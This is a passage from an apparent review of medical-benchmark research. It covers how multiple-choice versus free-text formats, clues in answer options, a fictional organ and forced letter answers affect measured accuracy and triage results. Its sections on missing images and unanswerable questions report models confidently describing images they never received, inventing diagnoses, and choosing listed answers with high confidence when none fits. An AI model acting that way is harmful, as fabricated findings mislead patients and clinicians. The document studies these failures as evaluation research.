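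ReMedQA was mainly a test of reliability. Cocchieri and colleagues gave each question in seven versions: the original, a free-text version and five altered multiple-choice versions. The alterations included replacing the letters with Roman numerals, moving the right answer to position D, and asking for the three wrong options instead of the right one. The team then calculated ReAcc, the share of questions a model gets right in all seven versions, and ReCon, the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong.

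GPT-5-mini averaged 90.6% on the original questions, but its ReAcc was 58.0% and its ReCon was 62.8%. The hardest version of the questions replaced the correct option with "none of the provided options". Without that version, ReAcc rises to 72.4% and ReCon to 82.7%.

These measures are strict. A model that got each of six versions right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six right on only 53% of questions. The researchers also ran each version only once, and the reasoning models' answers involved some randomness, so some answers might have changed even with identical wording. The scores show that one correct choice is weak evidence of stable knowledge, but not how much of the instability comes from the format.

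### Guessing, elimination and recognition

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *x* of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest. Its expected score is *x* + (1 − *x*)/4. A score of 82.3%, the multiple-choice average in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, implies that *x* is about 76%. Blind guessing therefore accounts for about 6 of the 31 points between that score and the free-text average of 50.9%, leaving about 25 that it doesn't explain.

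Weaker models gain more from guessing because they guess on more questions. The same formula gives a gain of about 3 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 12 for Llama 3.1 8B.

A model that doesn't know the answer may still be able to rule out some of the distractors. The models missed 49.1% of the questions in free text, and their scores rose by 31.4 points when the options were listed. If they also got right every question they had answered correctly in free text, they chose correctly on about 64% of the questions they had missed. Random choice would give 25% on those questions. Ruling out two distractors every time and guessing between the remaining options would give 50%, for an overall score of about 75%.

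Narrowing the list to two options would still not raise accuracy to 82.3%, so the models must often have done better than that or given free-text answers that were roughly right but were marked wrong. One way they could have done better is by recognizing the answer, since a model may fail to name a rare disease from a vignette but connect the two once it sees the name. This is real medical knowledge, but a doctor who has not thought of the disease would not know to list it for the model.

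Under the exam writers' rule, a candidate should be able to answer a question with the options covered. Nearly all of MedQA's questions passed a GPT-4.1 check for whether they could stand alone, so it is reasonable to expect a model to answer them in free text. A question may still have more than one acceptable answer or level of detail.

### Clues in the options

Options can also contain clues to the right answer. Singh and colleagues tested this by hiding more and more of each question. When the whole question was hidden, their three models still averaged 6.7 points above chance on multiple choice, and GPT-4o scored 37.3%. Free-text scores were close to zero.

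Newer models did better with options alone in ReMedQA. GPT-5-mini averaged 45.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43.3% and GPT-OSS 120B 41.3%, against 25% for random choice. The prompt told them that they had been trained on the questions and should recall the answer or guess.

In one example, the hidden vignette was about a three-week-old boy whose left forefoot turned inwards. The options were a foot brace, fusing the joints of the forefoot, reassurance, and surgery to release the joints. From these, GPT-5-mini inferred that the question was about either clubfoot or a milder condition, metatarsus adductus. It reasoned that the milder one usually gets better by itself, and correctly chose reassurance. In another case, it was right by luck. The hidden question asked how long alginate, a material for dental impressions, takes to set. GPT-5-mini chose the correct answer, three to four minutes, on the grounds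 that a muscle relaxant lasts about that long.

These scores allow a rougher but more realistic estimate of guessing. If a model guesses correctly on 41% to 46% of the questions it can't otherwise answer, instead of 25%, an overall score of 82.3% implies that it can answer 67% to 70% without guessing. Guessing then adds 12 to 15 points instead of 6. This estimate may be too high, since a model is probably better at using clues in the options on topics where it already does well.

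Nananukul and Kejriwal tried a harder version of the same test, in which a model was given only the answer options and had to write the missing question. An LLM judge assessed whether the model's question tested the same thing as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9% and Llama 3.1 8B on 9.3%.

The researchers intended this as a sign of memorisation, since the benchmarks are public and models may have seen the questions in training. Their own checks point more towards inference. They took 120 reconstructions that the judge had accepted and had Claude Opus 5.5 rate each one twice. Both ratings said that 107 of them could be worked out from the options and standard textbook associations, and neither found a distinctive detail that only memory could supply. (The prompt had asked for a minimal question without invented details, which makes this a fairly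 weak check.)

In a second, stronger check, the researchers gave models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked for the rest word for word. Naming the dataset made almost no difference to how closely the completions matched the original text, and near-exact matches were very rare.

Models scored higher on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with answer options and 14.5 points without them. But questions that are easier to answer are also easier to reconstruct, and the link between reconstruction and accuracy disappeared when the researchers compared models on the same question. Removing the options also lowered accuracy on the questions that models could *not* reconstruct, from 81.0% to 48.4%. Familiarity with the questions therefore doesn't seem to explain the fall.

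The Spanish exam study provides evidence against the idea that simpler, surface-level clues raise models' scores. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón built a classifier that used only surface features, and it got 34.4% of the 839 questions right, about the same as always choosing the longest option (34.6%). The study did not establish whether these cues were linked to correct answers from GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 models (odds ratio 0.87, where 1 means no link; 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.04).

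This result makes it unlikely that crude tricks such as choosing the longest option explain the models' high scores on those exams. It is weaker evidence against clues in general. On about 80% of the questions, every tested configuration gave the right answer, which left little room for clues to make a difference. And using the clue in the foot example required knowing how doctors treat two different conditions, so that clue was not a surface feature.

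### A test about an organ that doesn't exist

All these studies used real medicine, so it is hard to separate knowledge from skill at taking tests. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tried to remove the knowledge by inventing an organ, the Glianorex. They built the test in four steps:

1. A physician wrote a short account of the organ, covering its discovery, anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests.
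2. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words.
3. The same two models wrote four-option questions from their textbooks, 488 in all, and translated them into French. The researchers shuffled the options so that the position of the right answer gave nothing away.
4. Fourteen models answered the questions without seeing either textbook. They included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two small models with extra medical training.

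The Glianorex is a fictional gland that nobody could have learned about before the test, so a score near 25% would be expected from guessing. Two physicians who tried 100 of the English questions each scored 27%. The models averaged 63.8%.

To look for the cause, Griot and colleagues ran further tests on DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model from March 2025. It scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% when it saw only the options. The options it chose were not significantly longer or shorter than the others, so it was not relying on length. Asking it to reason step by step barely changed its score but made it easier to see how it chose its answers.

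Some of the model's explanations relied on made-up facts about the organ, which usually led to a wrong answer. In others it applied real medical knowledge, for example by assuming that an autoimmune disease of the Glianorex would behave like other autoimmune diseases. It also openly used exam technique, choosing options that were more specific or looked more like an exam writer's work.

Reasoning from real medicine is a legitimate way to answer these questions. If a question describes an immune attack on an unfamiliar organ, a drug that calms the immune system is a sensible choice. The physicians could have reasoned the same way, but it didn't help them much. They said many questions depended on recalling invented terms, so they resorted to guessing.

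Another possible explanation is that language models wrote the questions. When a model writes one option from a textbook passage and makes up three others, the true one may be worded differently in ways that other language models detect and people don't. Using two models doesn't remove this problem, because both may produce similar differences. GPT-4 Turbo was also one of the models tested, so it answered some questions it had written.

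The experiment shows that models can score far above chance on multiple-choice questions about facts they never learned. We can't subtract the 39 points above chance from a MedQA score, because MedQA's questions come from exams written for people and may contain fewer or different clues. Models that did better on MedQA also tended to do better on the Glianorex questions, and MedQA scores accounted for about 60% of the variation in Glianorex scores. This could mean that exam technique raises both scores, or that stronger models are better at both tests.

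### Inflated scores and wrong rankings

In these studies, listing the answers raised some models' scores more than others, but the models' rankings stayed mostly the same. A benchmark with listed answers can therefore overstate what models know and still rank them in roughly the right order. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's results, the rank correlation between scores with and without options is 0.91 across the twelve models, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the top four models keep their places. In ReMedQA the correlation is 0.85, and the top five keep their places.

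These correlations are high partly because each study included both very strong and very weak models. Rankings are less reliable among models of similar ability. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, Qwen 3.5 9B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 6 points with answer options but trailed it by 3 points without them. A hospital choosing a small model to run on its own computers could pick a different one depending on the test format.

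Options may also make small models look closer to large ones than they are. Across six pairs of models from the same developers, the larger model led by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without. Nananukul and Kejriwal caution that the gap does not widen without options if it is measured in odds instead of percentage points, because the best models' multiple-choice scores are already close to 100%.

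## Do models still choose when the right answer or key evidence is missing?

When researchers remove the right option or a key piece of evidence from a medical question, many models still pick an answer instead of pointing out the problem. Models from 2026 usually recognize that an option is missing, but one of them, GPT-6 Sol, rarely chose "I don't know" when that was the right answer. Picking an answer may not reflect overconfidence, because a model may assume that the examiner wants the nearest option.

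Researchers could turn the chest pain question into either kind of test. They could replace the option "viral pleurisy" with "none of the above". The facts about the patient would stay the same, so a model that had worked out the diagnosis should now select "none of the above". Or they could write a version that depends on a chest X-ray and then leave out the X-ray. The remaining evidence might not support any answer, in which case the correct response would be that the question can't be answered from the information given.

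### Removing the right option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was now the right choice, and the team kept the 68 questions where it was. In March and April 2025, six models answered both versions of these questions, reasoning step by step:

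| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The paper's text confuses these falls in correct answers with the total number of errors. DeepSeek-R1 got 6 fewer questions right than before, but it got 11 of the 68 wrong in total. The text also swaps the falls of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, so the figures here come from the paper's results table.

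The estimates are rough because the test had only 68 questions. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's fall runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points. (Every bound in the table is a multiple of 1/74, so the team may have calculated the intervals from a slightly different set of questions.) Still, falls of more than 25 points are too large to be noise.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasoned would do equally well on both versions, so the lower scores on the new version suggest that models match familiar patterns. I think this goes too far, because the new version is harder. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* describes one example, a question about a newborn's in-turned foot, much like the one that GPT-5-mini answered from its options alone. In the original question, a model only has to see that reassurance is better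 than the other options. Once reassurance is removed, the model has to be sure that every listed option is wrong.

Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, tested how much it helps to list "None of the above" as an option. They gave eight models, including o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, questions that the models had already answered correctly, with the right option removed. One version listed "None of the above" in its place. The other left it off the list, but the prompt told the model to reply "None of the above" if no option was correct.

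All eight models often failed to reject a list of wrong answers, even when the list included an option for doing so. They were much less likely to reject it when that option appeared only in the instructions, and most then gave the right reply less than 40% of the time. Wen and colleagues expect people to do better, but they did not test any.

### Is choosing the nearest option a mistake?

Removing the best answer from a single-best-answer question may make the second-best a reasonable choice. If we removed pleurisy from the chest pain question, a doctor might well choose the blood clot, which still needs ruling out. "None of the above" would be right only if the question meant "What does she have?" rather than "Which of these is most likely?"

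After a clinician's check, Bedi and colleagues dropped 32 of the 100 questions, presumably because "None of the other answers" was not clearly right. This suggests that the problem is common. Wen and colleagues don't describe a similar check, so some of the failures they counted may have been reasonable answers.

A model may also detect that both options are wrong and still choose one because it was instructed to. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simple sums. One prompt contained the question 0 + 0, only the options 1 and 4, and an instruction to respond solely with A or B. The researchers gave credit for either pointing out the problem or giving the correct answer.

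GPT-4o got every sum right when the correct answer was listed. When both options were wrong, it never rejected both without a warning that the answer might be missing, and did so less than 1% of the time with the warning. It could add, so its choice of a wrong option is weak evidence of what it believed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also almost never rejected both options without the warning, but did so 99% of the time with it. The wording of the instruction also affected the results, as Llama 3.1 405B rejected both options 42.5% of the time with the original wording but 80% on average across six versions of it.

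The researchers saw similarly low rates of objection on 200 MedMCQA questions, so higher stakes did not seem to make the models more careful.

People make the same mistake, though less often. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers 27 ordinary questions and 3 with no right option. On average the volunteers spotted 2.02 of the 3, but 14 spotted none. They conclude that over 80% of participants struggled, which doesn't fit these numbers. The other 36 must have spotted 101 of a possible 108, so at least 29 spotted all three. People seem to have either realised that they could reject the options or never considered it.

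The behaviour could still cause harm. A clinic could easily build software that instructs a model to choose from a fixed list of diagnoses, and if the right one were missing, a model that followed the instruction would mislead the doctor. But the failure would come partly from the instruction, and a warning or an "other" option might fix much of it.

### Questions that nobody can answer

MetaMedQA, which Griot and colleagues introduced in *Nature Communications* in 2025, deals with some of these objections. Each of its 1,373 questions has four ordinary options, plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". An ordinary option is correct in 1,096 questions, so a model that always rejected all four would do badly. "None of the above" is correct in 115, and "I don't know" in 162. The "I don't know" questions include 100 about the Glianorex, an organ the team invented, and others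 that are malformed, such as those that refer to a missing image.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, ran the benchmark in September 2026 on GPT-6 Sol and on Jev 1.13, a model that can't write text and only assigns probabilities to listed options. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), published in May, reports results for GPT-5.5 and the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. The table shows how often each model was right on each type of question:

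| Model | Ordinary option correct | "None of the above" correct | "I don't know" correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (with reasoning) | 94.6% | 73.9% | 8.6% |
| Jev 1.13 | 86.5% | 53.9% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 91% | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | about 65% | 19.1% | 25.9% |

(The two approximate figures are calculated from the models' overall scores.)

GPT-6 Sol detected a missing answer about three-quarters of the time but hardly ever responded that it couldn't answer. GPT-5.5, an older model, gave that response far more often. One likely reason is that GPT-5.5's May test also included a question about whether more information was needed, which may have been a hint that some questions were faulty. GPT-4o's results support this explanation. It chose "I don't know" on only 3.7% of the unanswerable questions with a plain prompt, but on 44% to 52% when the prompt included a warning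 that some questions might have no answer.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol had similar scores, 84.9% and 82.7%, and a model that never chose either of the two extra options could still score 79.8%. Warner and colleagues score MetaMedQA by accuracy alone in their benchmark suite, so readers would need the results for each question type to see whether a model can answer "I don't know".

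MetaMedQA also gives more direct evidence of overconfidence, because the September test asked GPT-6 Sol for the probability of each option. In 180 of its 237 errors, the model gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 90%. Its scores imply that 148 of the errors were on questions where "I don't know" was correct. Even if the other 89 errors were all among the 180, at least 91 of the 148 were too. The closed list of options doesn't explain this confidence, since it included options for a missing answer and an unanswerable question.

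The 8.6% figure may still make GPT-6 Sol look worse than it is. "None of the above" is arguably a reasonable answer to a question about an organ that doesn't exist, but MetaMedQA marks it wrong. Jev chose it for 38 of the 100 Glianorex questions, "I don't know" for 10 and an ordinary option for the other 52. Models also score well above chance on Glianorex questions, so choosing an ordinary option may be a reasonable strategy for maximizing the score.

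In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) makes the related objection that multiple choice assumes the test-taker reads the question as its author intended. In July 2025 Hills gave GPT-4o a MetaMedQA question about "Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder". The model picked a definite answer, but when Hills then asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that the disorder appeared to be hypothetical or fictional. It also recognised as fictional a disease that Hills had made up and that it could not have seen in training.

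GPT-4o could therefore recognise the problem, but only after a hint. Asking "Could you be wrong?" might also make a model doubt a correct answer. None of Hills's three examples starts with a correct answer, so they don't test this. A patient who trusts the first answer may also never ask the follow-up question.

### Questions about missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 open-ended questions about images in 20 categories, some of them medical, and sent them to models without the images. One question asked what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray. There were no answer options and no instructions to choose anything, so a model was free to reply that it couldn't see an image. The question format is therefore harder to blame if it answered as though it could.

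The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions common in benchmark prompts raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

Models also made things up in free text, which suggests that the forced-choice format isn't the only cause. The prompts did make the fabrication worse. The test is realistic, because uploads sometimes fail and a patient may forget to attach a photo.

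Some of the invented findings could cause harm. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together were more common. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment.

The team also removed the images from existing multiple-choice benchmarks. One was MedXpertQA-MM, which has 2,000 medical questions with five options each, so random guessing would score 20%:

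| Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% |

Asadi and colleagues report that four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half on this benchmark.

Gu (2025) similarly found that leading models could often guess the right answer with key inputs removed, yet slight changes to the prompt could confuse them. The models also made up convincing but flawed reasoning. This stress test was first released as a preprint and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026.

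The text of a question may contain enough information to answer it, so a high score without images alone isn't evidence of overconfidence. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading image-reading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. When the text is enough to suggest an answer, the best reply might be that answer with a note that the image is missing, but a test that accepts only a letter doesn't show whether the model detected the missing image.

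When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without saying so. They suggest that a model that behaves as if it has the image picks up hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when openly guessing. This explanation is tentative because they compared the two approaches on only one model.

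### Choosing to ask for more information

A doctor who lacks a key finding usually tries to get it, and a few tests include this as an answer option. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions designed to trigger a familiar response that is wrong in context, and 53 of them include the option to seek more information.

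One question describes a lethargic patient who was born without a brain and takes a blood thinner. Lethargy in someone taking a blood thinner often suggests a brain bleed, but this patient cannot have one. The lethargy may not be new, and the right response is to learn more about the patient's history before treating anything. GPT-4o treated a brain bleed as possible.

DeepSeek-R1 scored highest among the models at 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% each and o1 at 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%, significantly higher than any model. None of the models is newer than January 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

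Kim and colleagues also found signs of overconfidence. They asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and treated agreement between the answers as a measure of confidence. Even the best models gave the same answer more often than their accuracy justified. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, though, and a model that repeats the same wrong answer might still express doubt if asked.

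The comparison with physicians is a strength of this study, but it also shows how hard the questions were. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians answered incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on those 20, and the physicians averaged 36%. The researchers wrote the questions to exploit suspected weaknesses in language models, and they acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to see such cases. The overall scores also combine questions that include an option to ask for more information with questions that don't, so they can't be used to measure how often models failed to ask when they should have.

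A better test would present each ordinary case twice, once in full and once without the finding that settles it, and let the model ask for more information both times. To pass, a model would have to answer the complete cases and ask for more information on the incomplete ones. Clinicians would first confirm that the missing finding matters, and doctors would then take the same test under the same instructions. Running the test with and without a warning that some cases are incomplete would help distinguish a model that can't detect the gap from one that treats an answer as required.

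## Can the answer format change a triage result?

The answer format can change a triage result, sometimes greatly, but free text doesn't always make a model look better. The clearest evidence comes from a dispute about triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In February 2026 a study reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the reference standard required. The chatbot had to answer with one of four letters. Another team gave the same emergencies to six other models and found under-triage rates from 17% to 50% depending on the format, with the highest rate in free text.

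### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it from 9 to 11 January, when it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 versions by changing the patient's race and gender, adding a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, or adding an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 responses.

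The prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence rating and one of these letters:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: book a doctor's appointment for some time in the next few weeks
- C: get seen by a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

It also told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. The chatbot could express doubt in its explanation, but only the letter counted.

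Three doctors set the answer key using clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring letters, and 24 vignettes had a key of "C or D". Only four vignettes had D as the sole correct answer. They described just two patients, one having an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The 51.6% comes entirely from these four:

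| Vignette | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| DKA, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, and every error was a C. For DKA alone, the rate was 16%.

The 16 variants of a vignette are nearly the same case, so the 64 responses are much better evidence of how ChatGPT Health handled these two patients than of how it handles emergencies in general. On 27 January the team tested four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. The chatbot chose D in all 128 responses. Pooling both sets would lower the under-triage rate to 17%, but that wouldn't be a better estimate of real-world performance, because both rates depend on which emergencies the researchers chose.

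Senior author Girish Nadkarni draws a similar distinction in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), saying that the chatbot got textbook emergencies right but in more complicated cases often misjudged how long a patient could wait.

The explanations suggest that the letter format didn't cause all the errors. In the asthma responses that Ramaswamy and colleagues published, the chatbot wrote that the patient could still speak in full sentences and wasn't using neck muscles to breathe, then advised a prompt medical evaluation. In one DKA response, it identified "early or mild" DKA from the blood tests but chose C. The written advice in these examples was about as urgent as the chosen letter. The four options may still have influenced the explanations, because the chatbot received them before it wrote anything.

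### The reviewer's objection and OpenAI's response

One of the study's peer reviewers objected to the forced answers before publication. The reviewer thought that real patients wouldn't write such prompts, and that the chatbot might hedge more if it could answer freely. The reviewer suggested collecting open-ended answers instead and mapping them to the four levels afterwards.

Ramaswamy and colleagues replied in the published peer review file that they had chosen the format deliberately, because a forced letter gives a reproducible result in categories fixed in advance and leaves less room for subjective interpretation. They also said they had used a single prompt template and had not tested other wording. They added a limitation to the paper, saying that the format doesn't capture "the hedged, multi-contingency advice that open-ended interaction might produce".

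The defence of forced-choice formats is reasonable, since anyone can check a letter against a key. But a result that is reproducible in one format may not hold in another, and testing with a single template can't show whether it does.

In the second round, the same reviewer pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions and that asthma accounted for most of the errors. The reviewer added that the 960 responses were not 960 separate stress tests, because most of the variations had little effect on the chatbot's answers.

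OpenAI objected to the format too. Spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not to give a triage recommendation from a single prompt. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health would have sent the asthma patient to hospital after a longer conversation.

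The product has also changed since January, so the January results may not apply to the current version. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (18 June 2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when a person may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context.

### An asthma case that flipped

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies that tested the effect of the answer format. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in the researchers' region, so they used other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all older than the strongest models of late 2026.

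Study 1 used 17 new scenarios written by language models under a doctor's direction. Five models answered them both in the original forced-letter format and as ordinary patient messages with no restrictions on the reply. Two LLM judges converted the free-text replies into letters. Average accuracy was 63.6% with the forced letter and 70.1% in free text.

One asthma scenario produced a much larger difference. The team kept its content the same and changed only the form of the answer, running each version 25 times per model:

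| Model | Emergency care advised, forced letter | Emergency care advised, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models' scores rose from 0–24% to 100%, and the two Claude models' scores didn't change. In smaller tests, the team separately added the ban on questions, the word limit and the instruction to use only the message. None had as large an effect as requiring a letter answer.

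This is strong evidence that forcing a model to answer with a letter can make it look unsafe when its written advice is sound. But the evidence comes from only one scenario, and the wording of the message could matter just as much as the answer format. When forced to choose a letter, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in all five runs of a structured version of the asthma case and all five runs of a very short version, but wrong in all five runs of a more realistic patient message.

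Study 1 also contained a hint that free text might not help with the original vignettes. Two of the five models advised emergency care in response to the original symptoms-only asthma prompt, but only one of ten replies advised it after the team removed the answer scaffold.

### The reversal on the original vignettes

Study 2 used all 60 original vignettes and six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient might phrase it, without adding or removing facts. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the urgency or content. The models then answered both the original and the patient-style wording, with a letter and in free text:

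| Wording | Answer | Accuracy on 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Forced letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, on identical patient-style messages, forced-letter answers scored 5.7 points higher overall than free-text answers, and under-triage of emergencies was less than half as common with the forced letter. Four of the six models gained between 4 and 13 points, while the two Gemini models changed by less than 2.

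The emergencies explain only about 2 of the 5.7 points, because they make up just 4 of the 60 vignettes. The judges classified more of the free-text errors as too urgent (170) than as not urgent enough (137), so free text didn't make the models less cautious in general.

The earlier versions of the paper reported only Study 1, and their title attributed triage failure to the evaluation format, "not model capability". The latest version withdraws the general claim that natural interaction rescues triage performance, and its title now reads "not only model capability".

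Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons why the two studies disagree. First, Study 1 used different cases, and some of its patient messages left out measurements. Second, it removed the system prompt (the background instructions to the model) at the same time as the requirement to answer with a letter. The third, which they consider the most important, is the effect of having a judge turn free-text answers into letters.

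### How a judge turns advice into a letter

The symptoms-only DKA vignette is a good example. The patient has type 1 diabetes and symptoms that suggest DKA, but the message contains no blood results. In free text, the models typically gave advice along these lines:

> This looks like DKA. Check your glucose and ketones now and get seen today. Go to the emergency department if they are high or you can't check them.

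This answer is conditional because the model has no information about the patient's level of ketones, which are acids that build up in DKA. If the level is high, or the patient has no way to test it, the advice is to go to the emergency department. Otherwise, a same-day appointment is enough.

The two LLM judges had to reduce this answer to one letter, with instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies. The main recommendation was "get seen today", which fits none of the four options. It falls between C, "within 24 to 48 hours", and D, "go to the emergency room now". The judges often chose C, which counted as under-triage.

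But a patient who followed the advice would probably have ended up in the emergency department. In the paired vignette with test results, the patient's blood ketones were 2.8 mmol/L (normal is below 0.4).

When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D every time. The full results for the four emergencies show where the formats differ:

| Vignette | Original wording, letter | Patient-style, letter | Patient-style, free text (first judge / second judge) |
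|---|---|---|---|
| DKA, with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 / 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 3 / 6 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 7 / 8 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 / 0 of 12 |

(The figures are the number of responses classified as D.)

Every free-text answer that the judges counted as under-triage was a C, as in the ChatGPT Health study. The judges also disagreed. Of the models' 6 free-text replies to the original wording of the symptoms-only DKA vignette, one judge classified 1 as D and the other classified 5 as D.

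Across the whole test, a keyword search found that 60% of free-text replies to the patient-style messages made the decision to seek more urgent care depend on missing information, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. The original prompt told the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question.

Whether a conditional answer is good enough depends on the patient. Someone with a ketone meter at home can act on it immediately, but a frightened or confused patient may remember only "get seen today". Some answers also include unnecessary conditions. In the DKA vignette with test results, the message already included the high ketone result, so the advice didn't need to depend on it.

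### A disputed answer key

Excluding the symptoms-only asthma vignette from Study 2 reduces both forced-letter under-triage rates to zero and the rate for patient-style free text from 50% to 33%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether D is the right answer for the patient in that vignette.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the asthma patient needs emergency care because a raised carbon dioxide level, a reduced peak flow (a measure of how fast the patient can breathe out) and low oxygen together point to impending respiratory failure. The symptoms-only version leaves out all three measurements but keeps emergency care (D) as the correct answer. The patient has used an inhaler four times with partial relief and can still speak in full sentences. Fraile Navarro and colleagues question whether D is the only defensible answer for this version, and the doctor who reviewed a sample of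 their results did not think it was.

In a follow-up on 15 contested answers, that doctor's own choice fell within the key's accepted range only 6 times. This was one doctor's view of deliberately difficult cases, and the three doctors who set the key had agreed closely with each other. Still, some of the answers scored as model errors may reflect disagreement between doctors.

The prompt can affect scores as much as the answer key. In a further test, the team added instructions to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition was from how soon the patient needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant's score rose from 86.7% with the plain forced-letter prompt to 90.0%, the best result in the paper, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. The team ran this test only once, so small differences may be noise, but Gemini's 15-point fall is harder to attribute to noise.

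### What the replication can't separate

The gap between 50% and 21% on identical messages has two possible explanations. The models may have given the same advice in both formats, with the judges rounding it down to C and the models rounding it up to D. Or having to choose a letter may have changed the advice itself, for example by making the models more cautious when they could no longer attach conditions.

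Study 2 can't distinguish these explanations because the model generated a new response for each format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the advice as identical, which the study can't establish. Researchers could narrow down the explanations by giving a model its own free-text reply and asking it to choose the matching letter. If it chose D where the judge had chosen C, the conversion from text to letter would explain the gap for that reply.

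The formats also differed in smaller ways. The original prompt asked for an explanation and a confidence rating, while the patient-style forced-letter prompt allowed only a letter. Judges could make mistakes on free-text answers, whereas software read the letters directly.

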